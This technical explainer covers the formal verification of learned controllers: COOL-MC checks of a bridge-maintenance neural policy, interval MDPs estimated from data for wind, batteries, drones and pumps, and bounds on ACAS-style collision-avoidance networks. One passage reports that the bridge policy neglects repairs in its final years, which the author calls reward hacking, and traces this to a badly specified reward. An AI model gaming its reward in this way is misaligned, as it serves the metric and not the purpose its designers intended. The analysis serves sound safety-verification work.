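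The network would satisfy a requirement of at most 5% but violate one of at most 1%. Analysis of the full MDP shows that some policy achieves a probability of 0 for each of these events. If a replacement always restores a bridge to grade 9, a policy could avoid failure altogether by replacing one bridge every second year, in turn. This fixed schedule costs 8 units per cycle and requires no neural network or inspections. No bridge waits more than six years for its next replacement, so none falls below grade 3.

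Bridges lose one grade at a time, so they always reach the critical grades before they fail. A bridge that becomes critical fails before the end of the 20 years in about 30% of cases (3.55/11.9). The network makes at least one more decision between grade 2 and failure, and that decision is apparently often a poor one.

The tiny probability of an empty budget may result from the rule for unaffordable actions, not from the cautious spending that Gross infers. In a third of the states, the network selects minor maintenance for two bridges and major maintenance for one, which costs 4 units. The budget averages 2.5 units a year. A controller that selected this action every year would have 2 units left after two years. In the third year the simulator would replace its choice with doing nothing, so the budget would stay at 2 and never reach zero, and the bridges would go without repairs. The same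 rule could explain why the probability of an empty budget rose only to 0.002% when Gross replaced every minor repair with a major one, which costs twice as much.

Gross does not count the states in which the substitution occurred. COOL-MC could count them, since it can label states by any criterion the user specifies. Whatever the count, the 3.55% applies to the network together with the substitution rule. If an authority handled unaffordable requests differently, say by carrying out the cheapest part of them, the Markov chain and the failure probability would change.

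The figure also applies only to one network, trained once with one random seed. Another run would produce different weights and probably a different figure, and one run doesn't show how much the probability varies. Assessing the training method would require repeating the procedure with several seeds.

### Feeding the network a false year

COOL-MC can change the network's input without changing the model. Gross used this to test whether the policy neglects the bridges when the 20 years are nearly over. COOL-MC replaced the true year with the matching year of the last budget cycle, so the network received year 16 instead of years 0, 4, 8 and 12, year 17 instead of years 1, 5, 9 and 13, and so on. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%.

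The reward explains why a network would learn this. A minor repair reduces the reward by 1/12, or 0.083. If a typical year earns about 0.75, a failure with ten years to go loses around 7.5, so the repair is worthwhile if it lowers the failure probability by 1.1 percentage points. With one year to go, a failure loses only 0.75, and the repair would have to lower the probability by 11 points. Many repairs near the end only reduce the total reward. For example, a bridge in grade 5 with four years left cannot fail before the end, so any money spent on it brings no reward. Gross calls the behaviour reward hacking, meaning that the policy collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. One could equally say that the network solved the problem it was given, but that the problem was badly specified because real bridges have to stand after year 20.

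Further tests by Gross make it much less likely that the extra failures came from erratic responses to unfamiliar inputs. Training may rarely have included bridges in near-perfect condition in "year 16". But Gross also fixed the year within each of the other budget cycles, which produces equally odd combinations, such as badly worn bridges in "year 2", and the failure probability stayed at its original value.

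The same comparison suggests that the neglect in the last four years contributes almost nothing to the 3.55%. A policy that always treats the year as an early one avoids this neglect, but fails just as often within the 20 years. The damage would appear later, because the authority would start year 21 with bridges in poor condition, and a 20-year property does not cover that. An authority that set the year back to the start and used the network for a second term could not therefore expect another 3.55%. It would probably help to train over a longer period than the one being verified, or to reward good condition at the end.

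The taxi experiments show the same blind spot more starkly. Gross tested six networks written for two jobs, and all six completed both jobs with probability 1. When he extended the model to three jobs, four networks completed the third with probability 1 and two never completed it. The two-job results were the same for all six networks, so they could not have shown which ones would fail.

### What the network attends to

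Gross also measured how strongly the network's output reacts to small changes in each input, averaged over the reachable states. The score was 2.1 for the condition of bridge 1, 1.3 for bridge 2 and 0.9 for bridge 3. Even in states where only bridge 3 was in bad condition, its condition ranked sixth among the seven inputs. Gross regards this as a bias and suggests a network design that treats all bridges alike. However, the bridges in the model differ, so some difference in sensitivity may be justified.

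An input can strongly affect the network's output without changing the selected action, and only the action enters the Markov chain. When Gross reduced the grade of bridge 1 to three levels before passing it to the network, the failure probability changed from 3.547% to 3.542%. This input had the strongest influence among the three bridges, yet removing most of its detail did not make failure more likely. Recomputing the chain after a change is therefore better evidence of the effect on safety than the sensitivity scores.

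In the third test, Gross changed every replacement action to major maintenance, and the failure probability stayed at 3.55%. He concludes that replacement is unnecessary. This is true of the trained network, which perhaps seldom uses replacement where it would matter, but a better policy might depend on it.

### Why train a network if the model can be solved

Storm can analyse all 156,579 states of the bridge model and find a policy that never loses a bridge, so an authority with this model would have no reason to use the neural policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), another of Gross's studies, acknowledges that the same objection applies to its own model. The answer in both cases is that larger models can't be solved this way, but the Markov chain under a single policy may still fit into memory.

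How much the chain saves depends on how far the controller can steer the system:

| Model | States: full | States: under the network | Transitions: full | Transitions: under the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood bank | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

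In the blood bank, which Gross modelled on data from the Netherlands, the network decides how many blood platelets to order each day. Its orders keep the stock within a narrow range, so over 99% of the states become unreachable. On the grid, the obstacles move at random whatever the controller does, so nearly every state stays reachable. Gross, Jansen and colleagues could not analyse the full grid model on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but they could analyse the chain because it had fewer transitions. Building the chain took 52 minutes, and model checking took under four. For a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had 3.0 million states and 89 million transitions, and the calculation failed.

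These numbers allow a rough estimate for more bridges. With the budget unchanged, each added bridge multiplies the number of states by up to ten and the number of outcomes per action by about two. It also multiplies the number of actions in the full MDP by about four. With four bridges, the full MDP would have around 4 billion transitions and the chain at most about 4.5 million. With five, the chain could reach 2.8 million states and 91 million transitions, which is about the size that was too large for the laptop. More memory helps, but each additional bridge may need twenty times as much. The chain is therefore feasible for some problems where the full MDP is not, but this may add only two or three bridges, and a road authority typically looks after hundreds.

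Within this range, nobody knows how good the trained network could have been. In the blood bank example, the gap is large. The network runs out of platelets within 100 days with probability 2.9%, while the best policy does so with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without the solution of the full model, 2.9% might have seemed reasonable. The comparison is a little unfair, since the network learned to balance shortages against waste and the best policy for this one property can ignore waste.

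Gross also argues that small models are useful for testing networks trained in large or continuous simulators. An engineer can test such a network on a simplified discrete model and look for faults such as the neglect near the end. The probabilities would apply only to the simplified model, but the fault is in the network and may well appear elsewhere. This seems a sound use of the method as long as nobody treats finding no faults in the small model as proof that there are none in the large one.

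### Policies with random choices

PPO trains a network that assigns a probability to each action. Gross verified a deterministic policy for the bridges, so the 3.55% does not apply to a controller that samples its actions from these probabilities. Gross and Spieker's extension of COOL-MC covers such controllers, including the network that repairs the pump nine times out of ten.

The method loses much of its advantage when the policy is randomised. The usual final layer of a policy network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so the program has to follow every available action and visits every state that any policy could reach. In Gross and Spieker's game with moving obstacles, the deterministic version of the policy reached 625 states, while the randomised version reached 15,625, as many as the full MDP. The time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes, and the collision probability was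 the same. A randomised bridge policy could also reach all 156,579 states.

An engineer could drop the least likely actions and count their probability as immediate failure, much as the railway study counted long sequences of faults as a failed station. If the dropped actions have a total probability of at most 0.0001 in each state, the calculated 20-year failure probability is still an upper bound and exceeds the true value by at most 0.2 percentage points.

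In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Gross applies the same construction to policies from a quantum version of reinforcement learning.

### Querying only the decisions that matter

Querying a policy can take a lot of computation, for instance if it is a large language model. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to obtain guarantees by querying the policy in only some states. The program starts with the full MDP and computes the highest and lowest possible probability of staying safe from each state. It then ranks the states by how much the choice of action can matter there, queries the policy in the top-ranked states, deletes the actions the policy did not select, and recomputes the two probabilities, which move closer together with every round. If the lower probability meets the requirement, the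 program has verified the policy, possibly without querying it in most states.

At the pump station, the state with two working pumps gets a rank of zero because it offers no choice. With one working pump and two days left, the lowest possible failure probability is 0.0149 after a repair and 0.0595 after a day without one, so the rank is the difference, 0.0446. Querying the policy once in that state is enough to complete the check.

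The method reduces the number of queries, but it still needs the full MDP in memory, so it does not make it possible to check more bridges. Pranger and colleagues also offer a faster variant that groups similar states and tests only a sample from each group. This variant can miss unsafe decisions, so its results are not guarantees.

### Inspection errors and other remaining limits

COOL-MC's basic limits have changed little since 2022. The taxi study, among the latest work with the tool, still requires a finite PRISM model and a policy without memory. The restriction comes from the way the chain is built, which requires one fixed action, or one fixed set of action probabilities, for each state. Storm is not the cause, since according to Volk and colleagues it also supports interval MDPs and partially observable MDPs.

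For bridges, the most doubtful assumption is that the network receives the true condition as input. Gross cites evidence that trained inspectors can differ by several grades on the same component, and that they often miss corrosion inside the structure and erosion around the foundations. He kept the assumption because reliable data on inspection errors are rare. A controller needs a record of earlier inspections to make good use of uncertain ones, and the method in this section cannot check a controller that keeps one.

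The 2022 version of COOL-MC offers a partial remedy that needs no data on how often inspectors err. The user divides the grades into groups, say 0 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. For each state, the program collects all the actions that the network would select for any grade in the same group. This produces an MDP with fewer choices than the original, for which Storm computes the highest and lowest failure probability. The highest value is an upper bound for every pattern of errors within the groups, even if the inspector is too optimistic every year. It does not cover an inspector who mistakes a 6 for a 7, because these grades lie in different groups. Larger groups cover more errors but add more actions, so the upper bound can only stay the same or rise. Gross, Jansen and colleagues tried this method on a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge.

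## Wind power and batteries: probabilities estimated from data

Gross had to invent some of the wear probabilities in the bridge model. Probabilities for wind power can be estimated from data, because grid operators record the forecast and actual output of wind farms every few minutes. *Balancing Wind and Batteries* (Badings, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2021) uses five years of such records to model a small electricity grid with a wind farm and a battery as an MDP. A planning program computes the controller directly from the MDP, so the controller is not learned. But a neural policy for this grid would face the same wind, so any bound on its failure probability would depend on the same records.

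### Balancing supply and demand

A power grid's frequency rises above its target, which is 50 hertz in Europe, when generators supply more power than consumers use, and falls below it when they supply less. Large deviations can cause a blackout. Each day the grid operator schedules conventional generators to meet the next day's expected demand minus the wind power forecast. The actual wind power differs from the forecast, and the operator has to balance the difference at short notice.

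In the study, the controller decides every five minutes whether to raise or lower the generator's output, by up to 0.25 megawatts, and whether to charge or discharge the battery, at up to 2 megawatts beyond the day-ahead plan. It minimises the expected total frequency deviation while keeping the frequency within 0.1 hertz of the target and respecting the limits of the power lines, generator and battery.

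The test grid has three nodes, the points where generators, consumers and lines meet. At each node,

m · δ″ + d · δ′ = P − Σ b · sin(δ − δₚ),

where δ is the voltage angle at the node, δₚ is the angle at a neighbouring node p, and the sum runs over all neighbours. P is the node's power surplus, b describes the line to the neighbour, and m and d stand for inertia and damping. The rate of change δ′ gives the frequency. A surplus that does not flow out to the neighbours therefore drives the frequency up. Earlier methods replaced the sine with a straight line and optimised over a sample of possible wind patterns. Badings and colleagues kept the original equation and avoided sampling in the planning step.

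### From a continuous grid to a finite tree

Angles, frequencies and battery charge vary continuously, so the power grid has infinitely many states. The program needs only those the grid can reach from its present, measured state in at most three steps. At each step, the program gives the controller between 3 and 25 levels for each control variable, and the wind has finitely many outcomes, so the possible futures form a finite tree. The program does not round the frequencies and charges in this tree to a fixed set of values.

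The wind enters through the forecast error, the difference between actual and forecast power. Badings and colleagues divided the error into 41 bands and counted how often it moved from one band to another in German onshore data from 2015 to 2019:

P(i, j) = moves from band i to band j / all moves out of band i.

This gives a Markov chain with 41 states. The error usually stays in its band or moves to a nearby one. The records contain one value every 15 minutes, so Badings and colleagues interpolated them to match the five-minute steps. Interpolation smooths out changes in the wind between recorded values, so the chain probably understates sudden jumps.

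After each step, the program measures the new state, keeps the branch of the tree that came true, discards the others and adds a new layer at the far end. A day requires 288 such rounds. These are the average computing times per round on a laptop, with five levels per control variable:

| Look-ahead | One battery | Two batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.01 s | 0.03 s |
| 10 minutes | 0.14 s | 1.03 s |
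| 15 minutes | 2.09 s | 224 s |

Because supply must balance demand, a grid with one battery has only one free control variable and so at most five actions at each branching point. A second battery raises the maximum to 25. Additional grid nodes do not enlarge the tree, because they add no actions or wind outcomes.

Finer control levels significantly reduced the frequency deviations, while a longer look-ahead made little difference. However, the planning problem that Badings and colleagues describe spans 30 to 60 minutes, and their experiments cover at most 15 minutes.

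### What the wind study guarantees

The controller always respects the capacities of the battery and generator, including the limit on how fast the generator's output can change. But in 4.2% of the simulations, it failed to keep the frequency and the power lines within their limits. This figure must refer to simulated days, because if 4.2% of the five-minute steps had failed, hardly any day would have finished. Badings and colleagues left the failed runs out of their further analysis, so the reported frequency deviations describe only the days on which no limit was broken.

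The 4.2% is an estimate from simulation, not a bound from model checking. The tree could also be used to calculate the exact probability of breaking a limit within the next 15 minutes, but the study does not report it. Even that figure would rest on the assumption that the wind probabilities estimated from the data are correct. The simulations cannot reveal an error in these probabilities because the simulated wind comes from the same chain.

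Five years of 15-minute records contain about 175,000 values, an average of about 4,300 per band. Most of these values fall in the bands for common errors, and the largest errors, which endanger the grid most, are rare. If the error entered an extreme band only 20 times and moved from it to a worse band once, the estimated probability is 0.05, but the true value could easily be 0.01 or 0.2.

### From a count to an interval

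Suppose the pump station's operator has recorded 100 days on which one pump worked and a crew tried to repair the other. The repair succeeded on 50 days, nothing changed on 49, and the station failed on one. Dividing these counts by 100 gives the probabilities used so far, including 0.01 for failure, so the two-day failure probability is again 0.0149.

One failure in 100 days is also compatible with quite different probabilities. The usual 95% interval excludes values that would make the observed count too surprising. Its lower end is the probability p at which one or more failures would occur in only 2.5% of all 100-day records:

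1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.00025.

Its upper end is the value at which at most one failure would occur in only 2.5% of them:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100 · p · (1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.0545.

If the restoration probability stays at 0.5, the station fails within two days with probability

p + (0.5 − p) · p.

The single figure of 0.0149 therefore becomes a range from about 0.0004 to 0.079. More data narrow the range slowly:

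| Repair days | Failures | 95% interval for daily failure | Two-day failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.00025 to 0.0545 | 0.0004 to 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0048 to 0.0183 | 0.007 to 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0081 to 0.0121 | 0.012 to 0.018 |

An operator who requires a value below 2% could rely only on the last row. Ten thousand repair days is about 27 years of continuous repair, so in practice the data would have to come from many stations, and someone would have to show that the stations are alike.

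The confidence level describes the method of constructing the interval. If the operator could repeat the 100 days many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value, but nobody can tell whether this particular interval is one of them.

### Robust value iteration

An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper limit. It represents all ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie within these limits and add up to 1 for each action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the more general class of models in which the probabilities belong to a specified set.

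Robust value iteration works backwards like the ordinary kind, but in each round it also picks the worst admissible probabilities. For the lowest failure probability that a controller can guarantee, the rule is

Vₖ(s) = min over actions a of max over admissible P of Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′).

If the policy is fixed, as with the trained bridge network, the minimum over actions is unnecessary. Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum gives the most favourable case.

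The inner maximum needs no elaborate search. The program gives every successor state its lower limit and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the worst state and filling each one up to its upper limit. At the pump station, the 95% intervals from the 100 repair days are 0.00025 to 0.0545 for failure, 0.389 to 0.592 for no change and 0.398 to 0.602 for restoration. The lower limits add up to about 0.787, which leaves 0.213. Failure takes 0.054 of this and reaches its upper limit, and the rest goes to "no change", which rises to 0.5475. With one day left, the worst case is 0.0545. With two days left it is

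0.0545 + 0.5475 × 0.0545 ≈ 0.084,

slightly more than the 0.079 for a known restoration probability. The confidence falls, however. Each of the three intervals may be wrong with probability 5%, so all three are certain to hold together only with a confidence of 85%.

Having little data can also change which action looks best. Suppose long experience has established that the daily failure probability without repair is 0.05. On the last day, the worst-case failure probability is 0.0545 with repair and 0.05 without, so a controller optimised for the worst case does not repair the broken pump. It would repair the pump if the operator had more records of repair days, even if the share of failures in them stayed the same.

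The worst-case choice is made separately for each state, action and step. This keeps the calculation tractable, and it means that the bound still holds if the true probabilities vary from day to day within their intervals. It can also make the bound pessimistic, since the program may combine extreme values that never occur together. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, contrasts this worst-case approach with a second one, which assigns a probability distribution to the unknown parameters and gives a guarantee that holds for most of their values. (Interval models can also bound a neural policy over continuous states, where the intervals come from grouping states and not from missing data.)

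### Turning gusts into intervals

A large model has millions of transitions, too many to observe separately. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to reuse the same observations for all of them. The method applies to systems that follow known linear equations apart from random noise, such as a drone in gusty wind. It divides the drone's possible positions and speeds into regions, each of which becomes a state in the model. An action steers the drone towards the centre of a chosen region, and a gust then pushes it off target.

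The next state is thus the target plus a random displacement, regardless of the previous position in the region. The program adds each of the N recorded gust displacements to the target and counts how many of the resulting points fall in each region. It repeats this for every other target with the same gusts. It then calculates an interval from each region's count with the two equations from the pump station, but divides the permitted error β by N, which makes the result more cautious. For one failure in 100 repair days and β = 0.05, this division would raise the upper limit from 0.0545 to about 0.10.

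In the main experiment, the drone had to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle, with a probability of at least 0.75. The model had 25,515 regions and between 9 and 24 million transitions, depending on the number of sampled gusts. With 3,200 samples, the guaranteed probability reached 0.75. Badings and colleagues then simulated each controller 10,000 times, and the success rate stayed above the guaranteed value.

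They also planned with an ordinary MDP that used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. The resulting controllers succeeded much less often than the model predicted, probably because the planner favours actions whose risk the sample happens to understate. The wind-and-battery controller also plans with observed frequencies, but it uses far more data.

The confidence in the drone result is weaker than it looks. Badings and colleagues allowed each interval a 1% chance of error (β = 0.01), and the model has at least tens of thousands of different intervals. Those chances add up to far more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the model as a whole. For a satellite docking problem with 158,125 regions, they calculated that 95% confidence overall requires β = 7.86 × 10⁻⁹. With 3,200 samples, lowering β from 0.01 to that value raises the upper limit for an event that never occurred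 only from 0.42% to 0.85%.

The satellite bound, also from 3,200 samples, was 0.56, while the success rate in simulations was 0.74. Badings and colleagues computed this bound with a shortcut that merges similar states. The shortcut uses a different confidence formula, so the 95% confidence level does not automatically apply to the bound.

If no sample ends in a region, Badings and colleagues assume that a transition there has probability zero, although their formula would allow the 0.42% or 0.85% just mentioned. This assumption calls for caution in reliability work. It may make little difference for a drone in ordinary turbulence, but at a pumping station where 100 repair days had passed without a failure, it would set the daily probability of failure to zero when the true value could be 3.6%.

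### When a machine-learning model supplies the probabilities

An operator may train a model to predict a pump's failure probabilities from its age, make and vibration. Each combination of inputs gives a different Markov chain. Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, compute the worst result over all inputs in a given range, such as all pumps under 15 years old.

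The difficulty lies in the equation for the failure probability. For each working state s,

V(s) = Σ Pₓ(s, s′) · V(s′),

where x stands for the inputs and V is 1 in the failed state. With x fixed, only V is unknown and the equations are linear. When x may vary, both factors are unknown, and the task becomes a bilinear program, an optimisation problem that contains products of two unknowns. Such problems are hard in general.

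Intervals would avoid the products but lose information about how the probabilities vary together. Suppose that, from new pumps to old ones, the predicted daily failure probability rises steadily from 0.005 to 0.02 and the restoration probability from 0.4 to 0.7, because old pumps are simpler to repair. An interval MDP combines the old pumps' failure probability of 0.02 with the new pumps' restoration probability of 0.4, which gives a worst two-day failure probability of 0.0316. No pump has both values, and the true worst case is an old pump, with a two-day failure probability of 0.0256.

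Maaz and Chan use intervals only as a first step. Their program finds the range of each predicted probability and derives a range for every V(s). It passes these ranges to a standard solver, which has far less to search as a result. For decision trees of depth 8, this reduced the average time from 665 seconds to 1.7 seconds. The solver alone ran out of time on every neural network instance, even with a single hidden layer of five neurons. The new method solved all the networks with one hidden layer and most of those with two, but it often ran out of time on two layers of 20 neurons.

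They tested the method on a medical model of patients after cardiac arrest, with 20 states and a decision tree trained on 22,017 Canadian cases. The highest possible net monetary benefit, which weighs health gains against costs, was about 50% higher for men than for women. The decision tree predicts only the patient's condition on leaving hospital, which is the model's initial state. The transition probabilities are fixed and come from the medical literature, so the test does not involve the products that make the general problem hard.

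Maaz and Chan treat the predictions as the true probabilities, so their optimum is exact only for the trained model. This is a more serious limitation for reliability work. An engineer could turn each prediction into a range by adding a margin of error estimated from separate test data, but estimating that margin for rare failures again requires a lot of data.

A Markov model can also represent a learned component by its measured accuracy. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps people put on a coat and uses two trained classifiers to judge whether the person is comfortable. The model has a parameter for the probability that each classifier is right, which their software can estimate from logs and operating data. Another parameter, the robot's chance of picking up the coat, depends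 on the lighting and the position of the peg, so a value measured in one room may be wrong in another.

### When the environment changes

All these intervals assume that the future follows the same probabilities as the data. Badings and colleagues state this assumption for their noise samples and leave open how much of the guarantee still holds if the distribution shifts. In infrastructure it will shift, because a changing climate alters the wind, new consumers alter the load, and batteries and pumps wear out. The wind chain also reflects the forecasting methods of 2015 to 2019, and better forecasts would change the errors.

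Measuring the grid's state every five minutes corrects the starting point of each new tree, but it does not change the probabilities on the branches, so this problem remains.

More data can make an estimate worse if the failure probability has changed. Suppose the pump station has 10,000 repair days on record with 100 failures, and then the remaining pump begins to wear out and its daily failure probability rises to 0.08. After another 100 repair days with eight failures, the combined record gives a 95% interval of about 0.009 to 0.013, which is narrow but excludes the true value. The last 100 days alone give 0.035 to 0.152, which contains the true value but implies a two-day failure probability of up to 0.20. An operator therefore has to choose between including old data that may mislead and using only recent data, which leave a wide range.

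*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) offers one way to manage this choice. Its method updates the intervals as observations arrive, and they can shift as well as narrow. The program can stop at any time and compute a robust policy and its worst-case performance. Immediately after a sudden change, though, the intervals still reflect mostly old observations, so the stated worst case may be too optimistic.

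If the probabilities change on a known schedule, such as with the seasons, the engineer can estimate a separate set for each period, which requires correspondingly more data. For slow wear, the engineer can widen the interval in advance. If the engineer is confident that the pump's failure probability will at most double before the next review, the upper limit rises from 0.0545 to 0.109 and the worst two-day failure probability rises from 0.079 to 0.152. The bound then explicitly includes the assumption about wear, which the operator can check against new failures.

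## Aircraft collision avoidance: a neural policy over continuous states

COOL-MC could check the bridge network because the program had only 27,856 states to query. An aircraft's altitude and climb rate are real numbers, so the possible states can't be listed. Even as 32-bit numbers, four inputs have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. Testing the network on a fine grid isn't enough, because its outputs at two neighbouring points prove nothing about the points between them. The wind-and-battery program avoided this difficulty by building each tree from one measured state, but a safety bound for collision avoidance has to cover every encounter, whatever the starting altitudes and speeds.

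### From a lookup table to a neural network

Airliners carry a system that warns the pilots of an impending collision in the last minute or so and issues an advisory, a recommended manoeuvre such as a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The present system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a lookup table that a program computes from an MDP. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains that the MDP assigns a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The program then works backward to score every advisory in every state of a grid. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

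The tables are large. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives turn advisories, and its table for these has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. At each of its 120 million grid points, the table scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The resulting 600 million scores take up over 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned the original table by a factor of 180. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the practical limit for older certified hardware at about 120 megabytes.

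They trained a network to reproduce the scores, with extra penalties for errors that could change the best advisory. The network takes up 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differs from the table's at 2% of the grid points. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.000127 with the network and 0.000155 with the table. The network imitates a policy that dynamic programming had already found, whereas the bridge network learned by trial and error. However, its advisories between the grid points are not copied from that policy.

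The probabilistic check concerns VerticalCAS, an open-source system for climb and descent advisories that only loosely resembles ACAS X. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) published it with *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, partly because some of the real systems were not public. These are the inputs of its networks in the version that was checked:

| Input | Range |
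|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the own aircraft | −8,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Vertical rate of the own aircraft | −100 to 100 feet per second |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | −100 to 100 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds |

The controller can issue nine advisories: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, and six orders to climb or descend at various strengths. It uses a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 25 units and about 3,000 weights. The controller must therefore remember its last advisory, which the model handles by including it in the state. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

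### Finding every advisory the network can give

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into boxes called cells. They then use a neural-network verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. For each cell, they use it to determine which advisories the network could give for inputs in that cell.

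The pump station can show how this works. Suppose its network also receives the water level x, scaled from 0 to 1, which has no effect on the failure probabilities. With one pump working, the network selects "repair" if the following score is positive, and "run on" otherwise:

d = 0.3 + max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5)

The two maxima are the network's hidden units. The aircraft networks use units of the same kind, called rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The lowest value of d is 0.3, so the network repairs at every water level. To prove this, the verifier calculates a range for each unit and combines the ranges:

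| Water level | First unit | Second unit | Lower limit for d | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.7 | repair, run on |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | repair |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.2 | repair, run on |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.3 | repair |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.05 | repair |

The first row fails because it combines the first unit's output at water level 0 with the second unit's output at level 1, and no single level produces both. This error shrinks in smaller cells, and three cells are enough for the proof. ReluVal, the verifier in the aircraft study, also tracks formulas. Between 0.5 and 1, both units are active and d equals 1.3 − x, which is at least 0.3, so the third row would already succeed with formulas.

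Failing to prove "repair" loosens the bound on the failure probability. With one pump working and two days left, a cell that allows both actions has a bound of 0.0975, because the calculation must assume the worse action. The bound falls to 0.0149 once the verifier has proved "repair" everywhere, though the network and its true failure probability are unchanged.

Uncertainty about the action in one cell also affects the bounds for other cells. Suppose the verifier has proved "repair" for the lower half of the range but not for the upper half, and the water level may move between the halves overnight. A station in the lower half certainly repairs today but may run on without repair tomorrow, so its bound is 0.0345, the figure for repairing today and running on tomorrow.

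For the aircraft, the program starts with a single cell that covers the entire input space. If the verifier finds more than one possible advisory in a cell, the program splits the cell and checks each part. It repeats this until every cell has a single possible advisory or has reached a minimum size. The final cells are larger where the network gives the same advisory throughout a region and smaller along the boundaries between advisories.

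Katz and colleagues saved time by evaluating the network at a cell's corners before calling the verifier. If the corners produce different advisories, the program skips the verifier and splits the cell, but only along the inputs for which the advisory changes from corner to corner. If all corners agree, the program must still call the verifier, because the advisory could differ inside the cell. This procedure took 656 seconds for the networks, compared with 2,500 seconds for halving every cell along every input and an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform division into minimum-size cells.

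### Value iteration over cells

The next step is the familiar backward calculation, with cells in place of states. From each cell c, an advisory a can have nine outcomes, because the model gives each aircraft three possible accelerations. Outcome i has probability pᵢ and moves the points of the cell to a region that usually overlaps several other cells. The bound on the probability of a near collision is

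V(c) = max over possible advisories a of Σ pᵢ · (max over cells c′ that outcome i can reach of V(c′)),

where the sum runs over the nine outcomes. Cells that overlap the near-collision region have the value 1. Both maxima can only raise the result, so V(c) is an upper bound for every starting point in the cell.

The outer maximum accounts for uncertainty about the advisory, as at the pump station. The inner one is necessary because each cell merges many states, and it can cause much larger errors. Suppose the cells are 100 feet high and the intruder climbs one foot per second relative to the own aircraft. After one second, only the states in the top foot of a cell have crossed into the next cell. If that next cell is more dangerous, the rule assigns the outcome's entire probability to it. The same thing happens in the next second, starting from a cell 100 feet higher. After 40 seconds, the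 calculated climb is 4,000 feet, while the actual climb is 40 feet.

Katz and colleagues reduced both errors by splitting more cells during the calculation. For merged states, the program splits the starting cell if the highest and lowest values among the cells that an outcome can reach differ by more than a set threshold. For uncertain advisories, it splits the cell if the bounds for the possible advisories differ too much, then runs the verifier again on the parts. A cell far from any danger can therefore stay large even if the advisory is uncertain. Pranger and colleagues use a similar idea to rank states.

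### Bounds and computing times

To compare the techniques, Katz and colleagues first fixed the intruder's vertical rate at a descent of 90 feet per second, which early tests had suggested was a difficult case. The bound is the highest value of any cell with 40 seconds left:

| Cells split during the calculation | Threshold | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
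| For merged states | 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| For merged states | 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| For merged states | 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| For merged states and uncertain advisories | 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Knowing the network's advisories almost everywhere was not useful by itself, as the first row shows. Nearly all the improvement came from splitting merged states. Splitting states where the advisory was uncertain quadrupled the time and lowered the bound by only 0.0037, probably because dividing along the advisory boundaries had already removed most of the error from uncertain advisories. Using the smallest cell size everywhere would have required 236 million cells.

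Analysing the full model, with a variable intruder rate, took about ten days on nine processor cores. If both aircraft start in level flight, the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0473. Over all starting states, the bound is 0.0605. This bound comes from a cell in which both aircraft are descending fast, with the intruder about 660 feet below. The own aircraft is descending about 22 feet per second faster and would pass through the intruder's altitude after 30 seconds if neither changed course.

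Katz and colleagues compared the bounds with 1,000 simulations per starting point and with ordinary model checking of the lookup table. For level flight, their graph shows the bound staying close to the other two curves and never falling below either. They don't quantify the gap, and 1,000 simulations could not have measured it precisely. If 20 of the 1,000 end in a near collision, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.012 to 0.031.

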